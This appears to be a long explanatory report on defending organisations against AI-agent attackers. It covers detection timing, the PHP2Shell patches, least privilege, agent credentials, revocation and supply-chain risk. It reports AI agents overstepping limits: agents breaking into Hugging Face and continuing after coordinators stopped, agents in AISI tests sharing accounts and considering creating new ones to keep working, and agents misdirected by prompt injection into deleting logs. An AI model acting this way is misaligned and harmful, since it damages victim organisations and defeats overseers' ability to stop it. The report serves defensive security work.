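Agents can also spend far more effort on a single victim than a person would. CyberScoop reports that Unit 42 was investigating an attack in which somebody used agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one company in less than ten hours. Leaving minor flaws open in the hope that nobody will try them all now looks unwise, and an agent could gain even more by returning to the same target for weeks.

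Lack of skill is also becoming less of a limit on attackers, though less evenly. Fagerland, who has nearly thirty years' experience, was impressed by some of the agents' work. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main application, searched public records for its other systems, found a control panel, and after hours of trial and error reported that they had broken in through a subtle flaw. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he told Reuters, referring to amateurs who run other people's tools. The attacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, but an expert can also write short instructions, so their length doesn't prove the attacker was a beginner.

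Symantec judged that its captured agent used no new techniques but lowered the skill needed to run a broad campaign. The attacker in Unit 42's case, however, described himself as a security researcher and did better by hand than his agent did. The explanation may be that agents can now replace a skilled person against carelessly run systems but, with the models criminals were using in 2026, were still unreliable against better-configured ones. The fifty-employee software firm in Irregular's example can no longer assume that expert attackers are too busy to target it. Ordinary good settings can still help it a lot, since they were enough to stop Unit 42's agent.

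Criminal attacks provide much less evidence that coordination has become easy. Attacks on 1,200 shops are separate jobs, and the agents working on one shop need nothing from those working on another. The 50 applications may have required agents to share what they found, or may have been separate jobs inside one company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did coordinate, but most of them ran on an unreleased model trained for teamwork. Criminals would get a similar advantage if their agents started sharing findings across victims, so that a trick that worked on one shop reached the agents attacking all the others within minutes.

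## Persistent access and the time defenders have

An attacker with cheap labour can reach more victims or work on one victim for longer. Security engineers call the second kind of attacker "persistent", but they also use the word for a foothold that is hard to remove, and AI agents have added a third meaning. The differences matter when an organisation discovers a break-in, because the attacker may be able to return immediately after the infected machine is cleaned.

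### Three meanings of persistence

Persistence usually means persistent access, where the attacker's foothold itself survives. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes an extreme case. Attackers put a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. It routinely survived reboots and the usual clean-up, and some of these intrusions lasted nearly 400 days.

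Persistence can also mean that an attacker keeps trying, even if it has no foothold because the defenders removed it or it never got in. A person in this position gets bored or finds an easier victim, but an agent continues until its budget runs out or its owner stops it.

Knowledge can also persist between agents. One agent may run for an hour and stop, but if it saved its findings, the next can start from them.

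Suppose the furniture wholesaler discovers its thief and ends his persistent access by wiping the bookkeeper's computer, changing her password and closing his second way in. If he did the work by hand, he has to decide whether the company is worth another few weeks of evenings, but if he used an agent, he can start another one that night. He can give it the old agent's notes on which account opens the customer database and which test server nobody updates. The new agent still needs a way in, but it can skip most of the reconnaissance and the ten days of searching.

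A hundred agents can read the same file of notes within seconds. Human criminals also remember things and share notes, but a new gang member needs days to absorb what a colleague wrote.

The July attack on Hugging Face involved all three kinds. Rebuilding the package server ended the agents' administrator access, but new agents started working on the server again once OpenAI resumed the tests. When the main coordinators stopped, the other agents continued, using what the group had already learned.

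### Detection as a race

Defenders don't have to keep every intruder out if they can find one before it gets what it came for. A simple model treats this as a race. Divide the attack into short slices of time, and suppose the defenders have the same small chance of finding the intruder in each slice. The chance that the intruder is still hidden then falls by the same proportion every day, which gives

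$$P(\text{found before the goal}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of days the attacker needs, $\lambda$ is the rate of discovery per day, and $e$ is about 2.718. If the defenders take ten days on average to find an intruder, $\lambda$ is 0.1. They then have an 86 per cent chance of finding an attacker who needs 20 days in time, but with the same monitoring, only an 18 per cent chance of finding one who needs two days.

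Faster attacks may also be easier to detect. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026), from a company that sells security monitoring, predicts that autonomous attacks will be "faster and noisier" than human ones. An agent that does twenty days' work in two gives monitoring software about ten times as many chances per day to detect it. If $\lambda$ rises tenfold, to 1, the defenders' chance of finding the two-day attacker returns to 86 per cent. In this model, the chance of discovery depends only on the product $\lambda T$, so if every action carries a fixed risk of discovery, doing the same actions faster doesn't make an attacker less likely to be found.

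This is right as far as discovery goes, but somebody also has to stop the intruder. If the response comes $R$ days after the discovery, the defenders have to discover the attack in its first $T - R$ days, and their chance of stopping it in time becomes

$$1 - e^{-\lambda (T-R)}$$

as long as $R$ is shorter than $T$. Otherwise it is zero.

| Attacker | Immediate response | Response after one day | Response after two days |
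|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (20 days, λ = 0.1) | 86% | 85% | 83% |
| Fast and quiet (2 days, λ = 0.1) | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Fast and noisy (2 days, λ = 1) | 86% | 63% | 0% |

If an organisation takes two days to respond to an intrusion, an attacker that needs only two days will finish before anyone acts, however many alerts the monitoring software raises. An organisation that has only faced slow attackers may never have noticed this problem, because a two-day delay hardly matters against them.

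Part of the delay comes from working out what the alerts mean. Rapid7 points out that a team which sees thousands of events but needs hours to reconstruct what happened is still behind the attack. At Hugging Face, responders tried to analyze the logs with commercially hosted AI models, but the models refused some of the work because the logs contained malicious code, and the responders had to move to an open-weight model on their own machines. Rapid7 advises teams to find out which models will do this work before they need them.

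An agent can also work slowly. Its owner can tell it to take one careful step a day, and it won't get impatient. That lengthens $T$, but it may reduce $\lambda$ by a larger factor. Human attackers found it harder to combine speed and patience in the same campaign. Defenders should expect some agents to work quickly over a weekend and others to wait for months.

### How long intruders stay hidden

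The median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Kutscher thinks the rise probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. The median was 122 days for espionage cases and the same for cases involving North Korean IT workers.

These two medians imply very different rates of discovery. In the model, a 14-day median corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.05, which would give the defenders a 9 per cent chance of finding a two-day attacker in time. A 122-day median would give them about 1 per cent. An organisation's $\lambda$ therefore depends on who is attacking. A careful spy may use methods that the monitoring software will never recognise, however long the spy stays.

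Dwell time is also a poor measure of how good defenders are. It ends when a ransomware gang leaves a ransom note, so the median can fall because attackers are finishing sooner. The figures also exclude break-ins that nobody discovered. Organisations first found the evidence themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases. In the rest, they presumably learned of the break-in from someone else, sometimes the attacker.

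Some criminal gangs specialise in breaking into systems and then hand their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection.

That 22 seconds measures only how soon the second group could start, and that group may wait for days. It is easily confused with the time an intruder takes to begin lateral movement. The best-documented figure for lateral movement by AI agents comes from a single, unusual case, in which agents took at most 13 hours to spread across Hugging Face's clusters.

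Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. The 22-second hand-off is therefore mostly the work of people who have good scripts and divide the labour sensibly, so defenders were short of time before autonomous attackers arrived.

### Trying again

An attacker that doesn't tire can repeat an attempt that usually fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

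$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent after ten attempts and 95 per cent after 300. A person might well give up after ten. On this arithmetic, a control that stops 99 per cent of attempts offers little protection against an agent that keeps trying.

But the attempts are often not independent. Two kinds of control might each stop 99 per cent of first attempts. If every control of the first kind fails at random, once in a hundred attempts, then 300 attempts will get through one 95 per cent of the time. With the second kind, one control in a hundred has a flaw that the agent can always exploit, and the other 99 have none it can use. Three hundred attempts get through a control of this kind 1 per cent of the time, the same as a single attempt, because if the first attempt fails, the rest will too.

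A well-built control is much closer to the second kind. Strong encryption doesn't weaken with repeated attempts, and a server without the flaw that an exploit needs will resist that exploit every time. In practice, an agent changes its approach between attempts, so real cases usually fall between the two kinds, and more time helps only while the agent has new approaches to try. Some models on ExploitGym ran out of them much sooner than others.

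The formula fits better when each attempt has a different target. If three hundred employees each receive a fraudulent phone call, their decisions will be more or less separate. An old network may contain hundreds of servers that different people set up and then forgot, each with its own mistakes. A tireless attacker is most dangerous to organisations like these, which have many ordinary weak points and nobody who knows them all.

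Failed attempts can also reveal the attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and each failure carries a 10 per cent chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of succeeding is then at most about 9 per cent, no matter how many attempts it makes. If the chance of being shut out is 1 per cent per failure, an attacker that keeps trying succeeds about half the time. Shutting an attacker out for good is hard, because blocking one Internet address or closing one account doesn't stop an attacker that can start again from another.

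### From disclosure to repair

An attacker who waits for a public announcement doesn't have to find a new flaw. When the software's maker publishes a patch, attackers study it to learn what was wrong, then try to exploit the flaw before each organisation installs the patch.

Organisations are slow to patch. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that half of the flaws known to have been exploited were still unpatched after 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). For flaws with no known exploitation, the median was 107 days. The data cover more than 9,000 organisations that Moody's rates and measure how long a flaw remains visible from outside (DIGIT, 2026, *Known Cyber Vulnerabilities Remain Exposed for 87 Days, Moody's Finds*). They exclude flaws inside a network, which an intruder uses for lateral movement.

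Moody's published this report in October 2026 but used data from February on flaws disclosed over the previous two years. The 87-day figure therefore reflects how organisations behaved before the most capable hacking models appeared. Moody's says repair times may have changed since.

Another measure, the age of flaws still open, looks much worse. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that at 1,293 firms, between 86 and 97 per cent of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old. This measure exaggerates how slowly firms repair flaws, because the slow repairs accumulate in it. If a firm learns of ten flaws every week, fixes nine within a week and leaves the tenth for a year, it fixes 90 per cent of its flaws promptly, yet at any moment about 64 per cent of its open flaws are more than 90 days old. But the backlog is what matters against an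 attacking agent that can check every old flaw, however quickly the firm fixed the others.

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit flaws vary widely. DIGIT reports figures from the security company Flashpoint showing that the average time from public disclosure to the first known exploitation fell from 115 days in 2024 to 44 days in 2025. Mandiant estimates that exploitation in 2025 began, on average, seven days before the patch came out. The two companies count from different events and probably studied different sets of flaws. A few flaws that attackers used for months before anyone noticed can also make the mean negative, so Mandiant's figure doesn't imply that the typical flaw is a zero-day.

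In SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*, Leroy Terrelonge of Moody's compares Flashpoint's 44 days with the 59 days that organisations take to fix flaws linked to ransomware, the ones they fix fastest. The comparison understates the danger for some organisations and overstates it for others. The 44 days end when the first victim is attacked, and most organisations with the flaw will not be that victim. An attacker who relies on people to work through the possible victims may take months to reach the rest. An attacker with agents can reach them much faster, as the campaign against 1,200 online shops showed.

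Moody's Ratings (2026) also found that sectors that left more exploited flaws unpatched for over 45 days later had more cyber incidents. Slow patching may not be the whole cause, since a sector that patches slowly probably neglects other security measures too.

### The PHP fixes of October 2026

By these figures, attackers should have won easily in October 2026, when two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, became public in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed bugs in PHP in 2024 but left them unfixed because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif built working exploits with the help of AI. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months secretly getting patches to the largest web hosts, then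 published them on 21 October.

Attackers had started before that, on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. Banks and airlines in Japan took services offline. Yet *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any attempt succeed. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said the agency had expected "a much faster track of the attackers".

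On 23 October, dozens of experts were still saying that no attempt had worked. Most public exploits needed ideal laboratory conditions, according to Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*. Three days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that one research laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. The confirmed successes were 35 break-ins on decoy servers that a researcher had set up to make the attack easy. By then, two security companies had withdrawn earlier reports of real victims.

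The millions of failures illustrate why attempts may not be independent. Botnets sent the same few unreliable exploits to one server after another, and these mostly failed for the same reasons each time. More attempts couldn't fix that, but a better exploit would have helped the attackers, and at least one existed. The head of the security firm Trail of Bits described his company's unreleased exploit as working against standard configurations under load.

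Opinions differ on why no wave of break-ins followed. Whittaker credits the early patches for big hosts, how hard the flaws were to exploit, and luck. Hunt (2026), in *Weekly Update 527*, doubts that the emergency response explains much, because a huge number of abandoned sites never got the patch and attackers didn't break into those either. Hunt's point is hard to answer, and it suggests that difficulty protected the neglected sites, while patches protected the large hosts from anyone able to exploit the flaws. Neither protection can be relied on next time, since a future flaw may be easier to exploit and word of it may leak months before the patch.

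On 28 October, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) described an attack that the Israeli security company Dream had observed on 25 October, the day before the reassuring reports. A group that Dream suspects of links to China had combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to take full control of 25 servers in four countries. Three belonged to an environment affiliated with the US government, although *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) gives the number as two.

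The group found about 19,000 firewalls of one make on the Internet, about 5,000 of which revealed their version. It narrowed these down to 240 in the countries it was targeting, all running the same version of PHP. An exploit too fragile to use across the whole Internet can work on a set of nearly identical machines, and this one worked on about one in ten of them. Dream inferred that AI had helped write the code, based on the style of nearly 40 scripts and the AI tools installed on the attackers' servers. That doesn't establish who made the tactical decisions, so AI may have been only a tool.

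The attackers then extracted credentials from the firewalls, and Dream found signs of persistent access to the system that manages accounts inside a US government organisation. That access would survive the PHP patch, so defenders who patched too late would also have to race to find and remove it. An organisation that installed the patch a day late could wrongly believe it was safe.

PHP then needed another repair because a further flaw had reopened the same route of attack, as Arghire (2026) reported on 23 November in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests that there had been no wave of mass break-ins. Quiet intrusions, however, might not have been discovered by then. If spies got in on 25 October and stayed hidden for Mandiant's median of 122 days, their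 victims would not find out until late February 2027.

The case is evidence against the prediction that AI turns every announced flaw into mass exploitation within hours. It is much weaker evidence that defenders have time to spare, because one researcher's team built a working exploit in less than a day, according to Constantin, and the successful attack on the firewalls came four days after the patches.

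### Evicting an attacker that starts again

Responders who discover an intruder often watch quietly for a few days so that they can find every foothold and remove them all at once, because removing one early warns the intruder to use the others. This is sensible when the intruder needs weeks to finish. If the intruder may finish by the next day, responders should first cut off the affected machines and accounts, then reconstruct the intrusion from saved copies and logs.

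Defenders need logs that go back to the start of an intrusion. Many organisations delete theirs after 90 days, which Kutscher notes would leave them unable to see how a 400-day intrusion began. An attacker may also have got in before a patch was installed, so Lojo (2026), in *After Black October*, tells teams that have patched PHP to investigate earlier attack attempts as well.

Evicting the attacker also requires making its notes useless. If the company cleans the bookkeeper's machine but leaves the old test server and the path to the customer database unchanged, the next agent can use the same notes from a new starting point. Before reconnecting anything, the company has to close the original way in and change whatever the attacker is likely to have recorded.

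Responders should first replace every credential the intruder could have read, whether or not anyone saw it used. An agent can copy hundreds of passwords and keys in the time a person takes to try one, and can pass them to other agents before the defenders find it. The credentials should all be changed together, because if the company spends a week replacing passwords one by one, an intruder who still holds an administrator's login can read the new ones as they appear. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now create administrator accounts that bypass password rotation, so responders also have to look for accounts that nobody in the organisation remembers making. Credentials that expire automatically within hours would shorten this work.

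Weekend cover used to be a precaution for organisations with a lot to lose, but smaller organisations need it too if attacks can finish in two days. The staff on duty need the authority to act, because only forwarding alerts to a manager's inbox doesn't reduce $R$. Kutscher wants teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, since the second group of attackers may be ready to start within seconds.

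A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, before holidays and illness. The furniture wholesaler has sixty employees and can't spare that many for monitoring. It can pay an outside firm to do it, or let software disconnect suspicious machines automatically and accept occasional false alarms. A false alarm on Saturday might lock the bookkeeper out of her computer until Monday morning, but most companies could put up with that a few times a year.

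## Permissions and credentials

An intruder who takes over an account can do only what that account has permission to do, until the intruder finds another account or a software flaw. If a company's bookkeeper can't open the customer database, a thief with only her password can't open it either.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user has only the permissions the job requires. They mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They also pointed out that when few programs have a permission, investigators have fewer programs to check if somebody misuses it.

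Many organisations have granted more permissions than necessary for decades without much harm. The risk seemed small because attackers had limited attention, so few would find an excess permission and fewer would work out what to combine it with. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI agents, which have plenty of attention for both tasks.

### Why unused permissions pile up

A standing privilege is a permission that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it. A bookkeeper might run payroll two days a month, but her account can open the payroll system every day.

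Programs also have accounts. The program that copies the company's files every night needs permission to read them, and the online shop needs an API key, a secret string that lets one program use another's service. Security engineers call such accounts, keys and tokens non-human identities. When the bookkeeper leaves, somebody will probably remember to close her account, but a program's key may keep working for years after the company stops needing it because no similar event prompts anyone to revoke it.

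Employees with too few permissions complain the same day because they can't do their work, but hardly anyone complains about having too many. Administrators therefore add permissions faster than they remove them.

In *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo describe companies repeating these old mistakes with AI agents. People share their own passwords with agents, or give them a long-lived key, because that is the quickest way to get a trial working. Anyone who finds such a key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs.

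### How small permissions combine

A permission graph shows each account or system as a point, and each permission that leads from one to another as an arrow. An intruder holds A, a low-value account, and wants to reach P, the production systems that customers use.

$$A \rightarrow B \rightarrow C \rightarrow D \rightarrow P$$

| Permission | Why a reviewer might accept it |
|---|---|
| A can read B's settings, which include B's key | Support staff need to see how B works |
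| B can start jobs that run as C | B writes reports and C collects the data |
| C can edit files that D uses | The two programs share templates |
| D can change P | Updating production is D's job |

Together, these four permissions let whoever holds A control production. Removing any one would break the path, but a reviewer who considers them one at a time has little reason to remove any.

Reviewing combinations by hand is impractical. A company with 200 permissions has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. At a minute per pair, the review would take more than eight working weeks and could still miss this path, which needs four permissions. There are about 65 million sets of four. Software can instead start at A, follow every arrow to a new account and repeat from there, following each of the 200 arrows at most once.

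Security testers and criminals were using programs to search Windows networks in this way years before AI agents existed, so the old assumption was already weak wherever permissions were well recorded. An agent can also find ways to gain access that no official record contains, such as a password in an old note. A person could find the password too, but reading through all the notes would be tedious.

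Defenders have an advantage over an intruder because they can search the company's full list of permissions, while the intruder sees only the permissions visible from the accounts it already controls.

Even a partial clean-up can help a lot. Suppose each account that an intruder takes over leads, on average, to $k$ accounts it didn't already hold. If $k$ is less than 1, the average number of accounts the intruder ends up with, including the first, is

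$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

With $k = 0.9$ the intruder reaches ten accounts, and with $k = 0.5$ only two, so removing fewer than half of the arrows cuts the intruder's reach by 80 per cent. If $k$ is above 1, the formula no longer applies and the intruder may reach most of the network. Real permissions aren't spread this evenly, since a few administrator accounts usually hold the most powerful ones. Removing a few of those permissions can therefore limit the intruder more than removing many weaker ones.

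### The confused deputy

An intruder doesn't need to take over a powerful account if it can get that account to act on its behalf. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write in the folder where it was stored, so that it could record statistics about its use. Users could also tell the compiler where to save some of its output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

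The compiler had one permission from the company and another from the user, and had no way to determine which it was using when it wrote the file. Hardy's solution was to have users hand over the permission to write to a file together with the file's name, which a user who lacked that permission couldn't do.

An AI agent accepts almost any request in ordinary language, so people can misdirect it in many more ways than they could misdirect a compiler. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six security agencies from five countries, gives an invented example. A company lets an agent install updates on its machines and gives it permission to change almost any file. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks the agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which the employee couldn't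 have done directly.

Hardy's solution would work here. If the agent had only the employee's permissions while handling the employee's request, the system would refuse to delete the logs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes to study how companies can link an agent to the person it is acting for.

Linking an agent's requests to the user it acts for doesn't stop prompt injection. If a bookkeeper's agent obeys instructions hidden in one of her emails, it still has her permissions, and a check on who made the request will identify her. Her company also has to limit what the agent can do while it is reading text from strangers.

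### Agents as insiders

An organisation's threat model therefore has to cover its own AI agents as well as outside ones, because its own can do damage whether or not an attacker misdirects them. In a ranking of the field's needs for *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts put better systems for managing agents' permissions third in importance. Some of the paper's authors disclosed that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, including one that sells tools for overseeing agents. Independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

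Operating systems have dealt with a similar problem for decades. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model to an untrusted user, and the software around it to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which decides what each program may do. An operating system checks each request and refuses those the user has no permission to make, rather than relying on users to follow the rules.

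Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents that run on users' own machines, including one designed mainly for security. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. They also gave the component that controlled file access the same privileges as the component that processed incoming text, so the file controls offered little protection if an attacker took over the text-processing component. Several of the agents' other protections also failed, even against attackers with modest abilities.

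Some of these agents' security rules were only written instructions to the model, which later text could cause it to ignore. Established operating-system methods could fix many of the flaws, but Pirch and colleagues think some of the agents' abilities are insecure by design. They left out managed coding assistants, which have tighter controls, so the results may not apply to those.

### Current guidance and practice

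The UK's NCSC published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026 and plans to replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to begin by deciding how much autonomy an agent needs. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. The NCSC counts every key and logged-in session available to an agent as part of its "blast radius", the damage it could do if something went wrong.

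The six agencies had gone further in May, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. Companies that let agents change production systems are ignoring that advice.

NIST's work on agents' identities is at an earlier stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the agency's February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST plans a project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply, and the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that companies needn't wait, because standards for limited, short-lived credentials already exist.

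Surveys give only indirect evidence of how often organisations review permissions before they deploy AI tools. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys* cites a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by the software company Postman. A quarter of the organisations had agents using their APIs in production. About three in ten let agents share credentials with other programs, and about four in ten hadn't worked out any approach to agents' credentials and identities. Organisations in this last group can hardly have reviewed their agents' permissions properly, but the survey doesn't show how many of the others had. Roy Katmor discusses the same "review gap" in Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026).

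### Inventory and narrower permissions

A company needs an inventory of its accounts, keys and agents because it can't remove permissions it doesn't know about. For each one, the inventory should list the person responsible, what it can reach and when it last used that access. The inventory works as a defence only if the company regularly compares it with what is actually running and refuses access to any agent or key that isn't on it, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend.

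An inventory mostly takes staff time, and the work never ends because people keep adding programs. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) points out that the cost of complying with security standards falls harder on smaller firms. An inventory is most likely to miss agents that employees run on their own laptops under their own accounts. The company's logs attribute these agents' actions to the employees.

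Once the company knows what its accounts can do, it can narrow their permissions, which removes arrows from the graph. The six agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the person using it. Narrowing takes skill because someone has to work out what each task requires, and a wrong guess stops the task from working. If the wholesaler recorded which permissions each account used for a month and removed the rest, it would also remove the one needed to prepare its annual financial statements in December.

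An agent's needs are even harder to predict. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose actions aren't fully predictable, and leave the question open. Pirch and colleagues found that the same written skill, a description of how to do a task, can lead an agent to use different tools on different occasions. The practical answer is to start with very little access and add more as the agent proves to need it, though old permissions can build up in the same way unless somebody removes them.

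Narrow permissions don't help when the task itself requires a dangerous permission. An agent that pays invoices can also pay fraudulent ones. The company can require a person's approval for large payments.

### Expiry and access for a single task

A short-lived credential is of little use to someone who finds it in an old log or in another agent's notes. A credential stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

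A credential that expires after thirty minutes still gives plenty of time to an intruder such as JadePuffer's agent, which corrected a failed login in 31 seconds. Expiry also fails if the intruder controls the machine that receives new credentials, because the intruder then gets each replacement. To use short-lived credentials, a company has to run a service that keeps issuing them, and if that service breaks down, every program that depends on it soon stops working.

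Some newer tokens work only if the program presenting them proves it holds a separate secret key. A thief who copies the token from a log doesn't have that key, but an intruder on the original machine may be able to use the key. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September.

A company can also get rid of standing privileges by granting access for one task and withdrawing it afterwards. Suppose each of the four permissions on the path from A to P is in force for one hour a week, at unrelated times. All four will almost never be in force together, but a patient intruder can cross one arrow, keep that foothold and wait for the next permission. Each wait averages about three and a half days, so the whole path takes about two weeks. If the defenders need ten days on average to find an intruder, they have about a 75 per cent chance of finding this one before it reaches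 P. With standing privileges, an agent might cross all four arrows within an hour.

This protection disappears if the intruder can get access just by requesting it. Somebody has to decide which requests are genuine, and a person who is asked every time soon starts approving carelessly. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this to an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one to make the requests stop. Approving a whole plan in advance reduces interruptions, but the approver may miss a bad step in a long plan.

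Access granted per task also fails if the software reuses an old approval. In another of the six agencies' invented cases, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker later compromises a scheduling tool that the agent uses, and the agent keeps opening customers' accounts under the earlier approval. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of systems that reuse the result of an earlier permission check. Checking every request prevents this, but it takes computing time and makes the agent depend on the checking service.

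### A separate identity for each agent

When several agents share a credential, the company can't tell from its logs which agent took an action, or stop one without stopping the others. Giving each agent its own identity solves both problems. It also lets the company give each agent different permissions, so an intruder who takes over one agent doesn't get the permissions of them all.

Each new identity has to be issued, recorded and eventually deleted, and an agent that creates further agents for parts of a task can produce hundreds of identities in a day. Administrators can't manage that many by hand, so the company needs software to do it. That software needs strong protection too, because an intruder who took it over could create identities of its own.

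Giving agents separate identities doesn't work if they share credentials. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reports that agents working towards the same goal shared accounts in AISI's tests. AISI had switched off the models' usual safeguards and hadn't restricted their Internet access, so ordinary office agents may be much less likely to do this. An intruder can also steal an agent's credential and act under its name. The logs will then show a trusted agent at work, which may delay discovery.

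The NCSC suggests that companies could withhold some credentials from agents. The agent instead sends its request through a separate program, which adds the credential before passing the request on. An agent can't reveal a key it has never had, so this would have helped against GTG-50020, the criminal who got an AI vendor's system to disclose its keys. But a misdirected agent can still make harmful requests, and the program will add the key to those too unless it checks them.

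### Fast revocation

Expiry limits how long a stolen credential works, but a company that discovers a theft should revoke the credential, which cancels it immediately. Waiting is risky because one agent can pass a credential to hundreds of others, as happened in the July attack on Hugging Face.

The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. Stopping the agent's own program may not be enough, since work it has started elsewhere can continue. Turner reports that the NCSC also wants organisations to be able to cut the agent's network access quickly and block its connection to the model.

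Revocation often does not take effect immediately. Many services accept a token without checking with its issuer that it is still valid, so a cancelled token keeps working on those services until it expires. A company that uses such services therefore needs short token lifetimes as well. Revocation also does not recover data that the intruder has copied or remove accounts that the intruder has created. AISI found that some of the agents it tested considered creating new accounts to continue their work.

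Revoking the wrong credential stops legitimate work. If ten programs share a key, revoking it stops all ten, so the person on duty at night may delay. Giving each program its own identity makes the decision easier because a mistake affects only one program. The company can also practise revocation during working hours to find out what breaks.

Software can act without that hesitation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it does something unexpected. To limit the disruption from false alarms, the wholesaler could have the software first suspend the agent's power to delete files or send money, but let it keep reading data until a person has reviewed what happened. That would prevent the worst damage to the company's own records, but an agent that can still read customer data and reach the Internet can leak that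 data.

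## Third-party integrations and the software supply chain

The furniture wholesaler can restrict the permissions of every account it owns and still lose its customer records through an account owned by someone else. Its newsletter service, for example, holds a key to the customer database. This is an integration, an outside service with access to a company's data or systems. The wholesaler also depends on a software supply chain, which is the outside code, packages, build tools and data used to make software. Outside developers wrote much of the software behind its online shop, some of which may come as packages, ready-made code that developers download and use in their own programs. An intruder who controls an integration or any part of the supply chain may not need to attack the wholesaler directly.

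### Four kinds of outside dependence

| Kind | The wholesaler's example | What the wholesaler trusts | Who can withdraw the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code it installs | The software behind its online shop | That nobody has tampered with the code or taken over its developer's account | The wholesaler can remove the code or refuse an update. The site that distributes it can take down a bad version, but not the copies people have installed |
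| Services it gives access | A newsletter service that reads customers' addresses | That the service guards its access token and uses it only for newsletters | The wholesaler, the service, or the platform that issued the token |
| Infrastructure that carries its traffic | The company that hosts its website | That data arrives unchanged, and that traffic from a familiar address comes from its usual owner | The wholesaler can move to another host, which may take weeks. The host can cut off a misbehaving customer at once |
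| Data it processes | Price lists and product photos from manufacturers | That opening a file won't run hidden commands, and that its contents are accurate | The wholesaler can refuse the file, but often has no contract with whoever made it |

One product can belong to several of these kinds. LiteLLM, for example, is installed code that also carries traffic, because companies use this free program to connect their software to more than 100 language models. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with it. According to the security firm CloudSEK, the attack collected cloud keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations (cited in Krebs, 2026, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*). A victim that deleted LiteLLM the next day still had to replace every key the program could have read.

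### Why long routes seemed safe

Companies usually judge a supplier by its own security, often with a questionnaire, and rarely ask about the supplier's suppliers. Suppose a wholesaler's newsletter service sends its statistics to an analytics company, whose developers all use a free tool that one volunteer maintains. An attacker could start with the volunteer and reach the analytics company, then the newsletter service, then the wholesaler.

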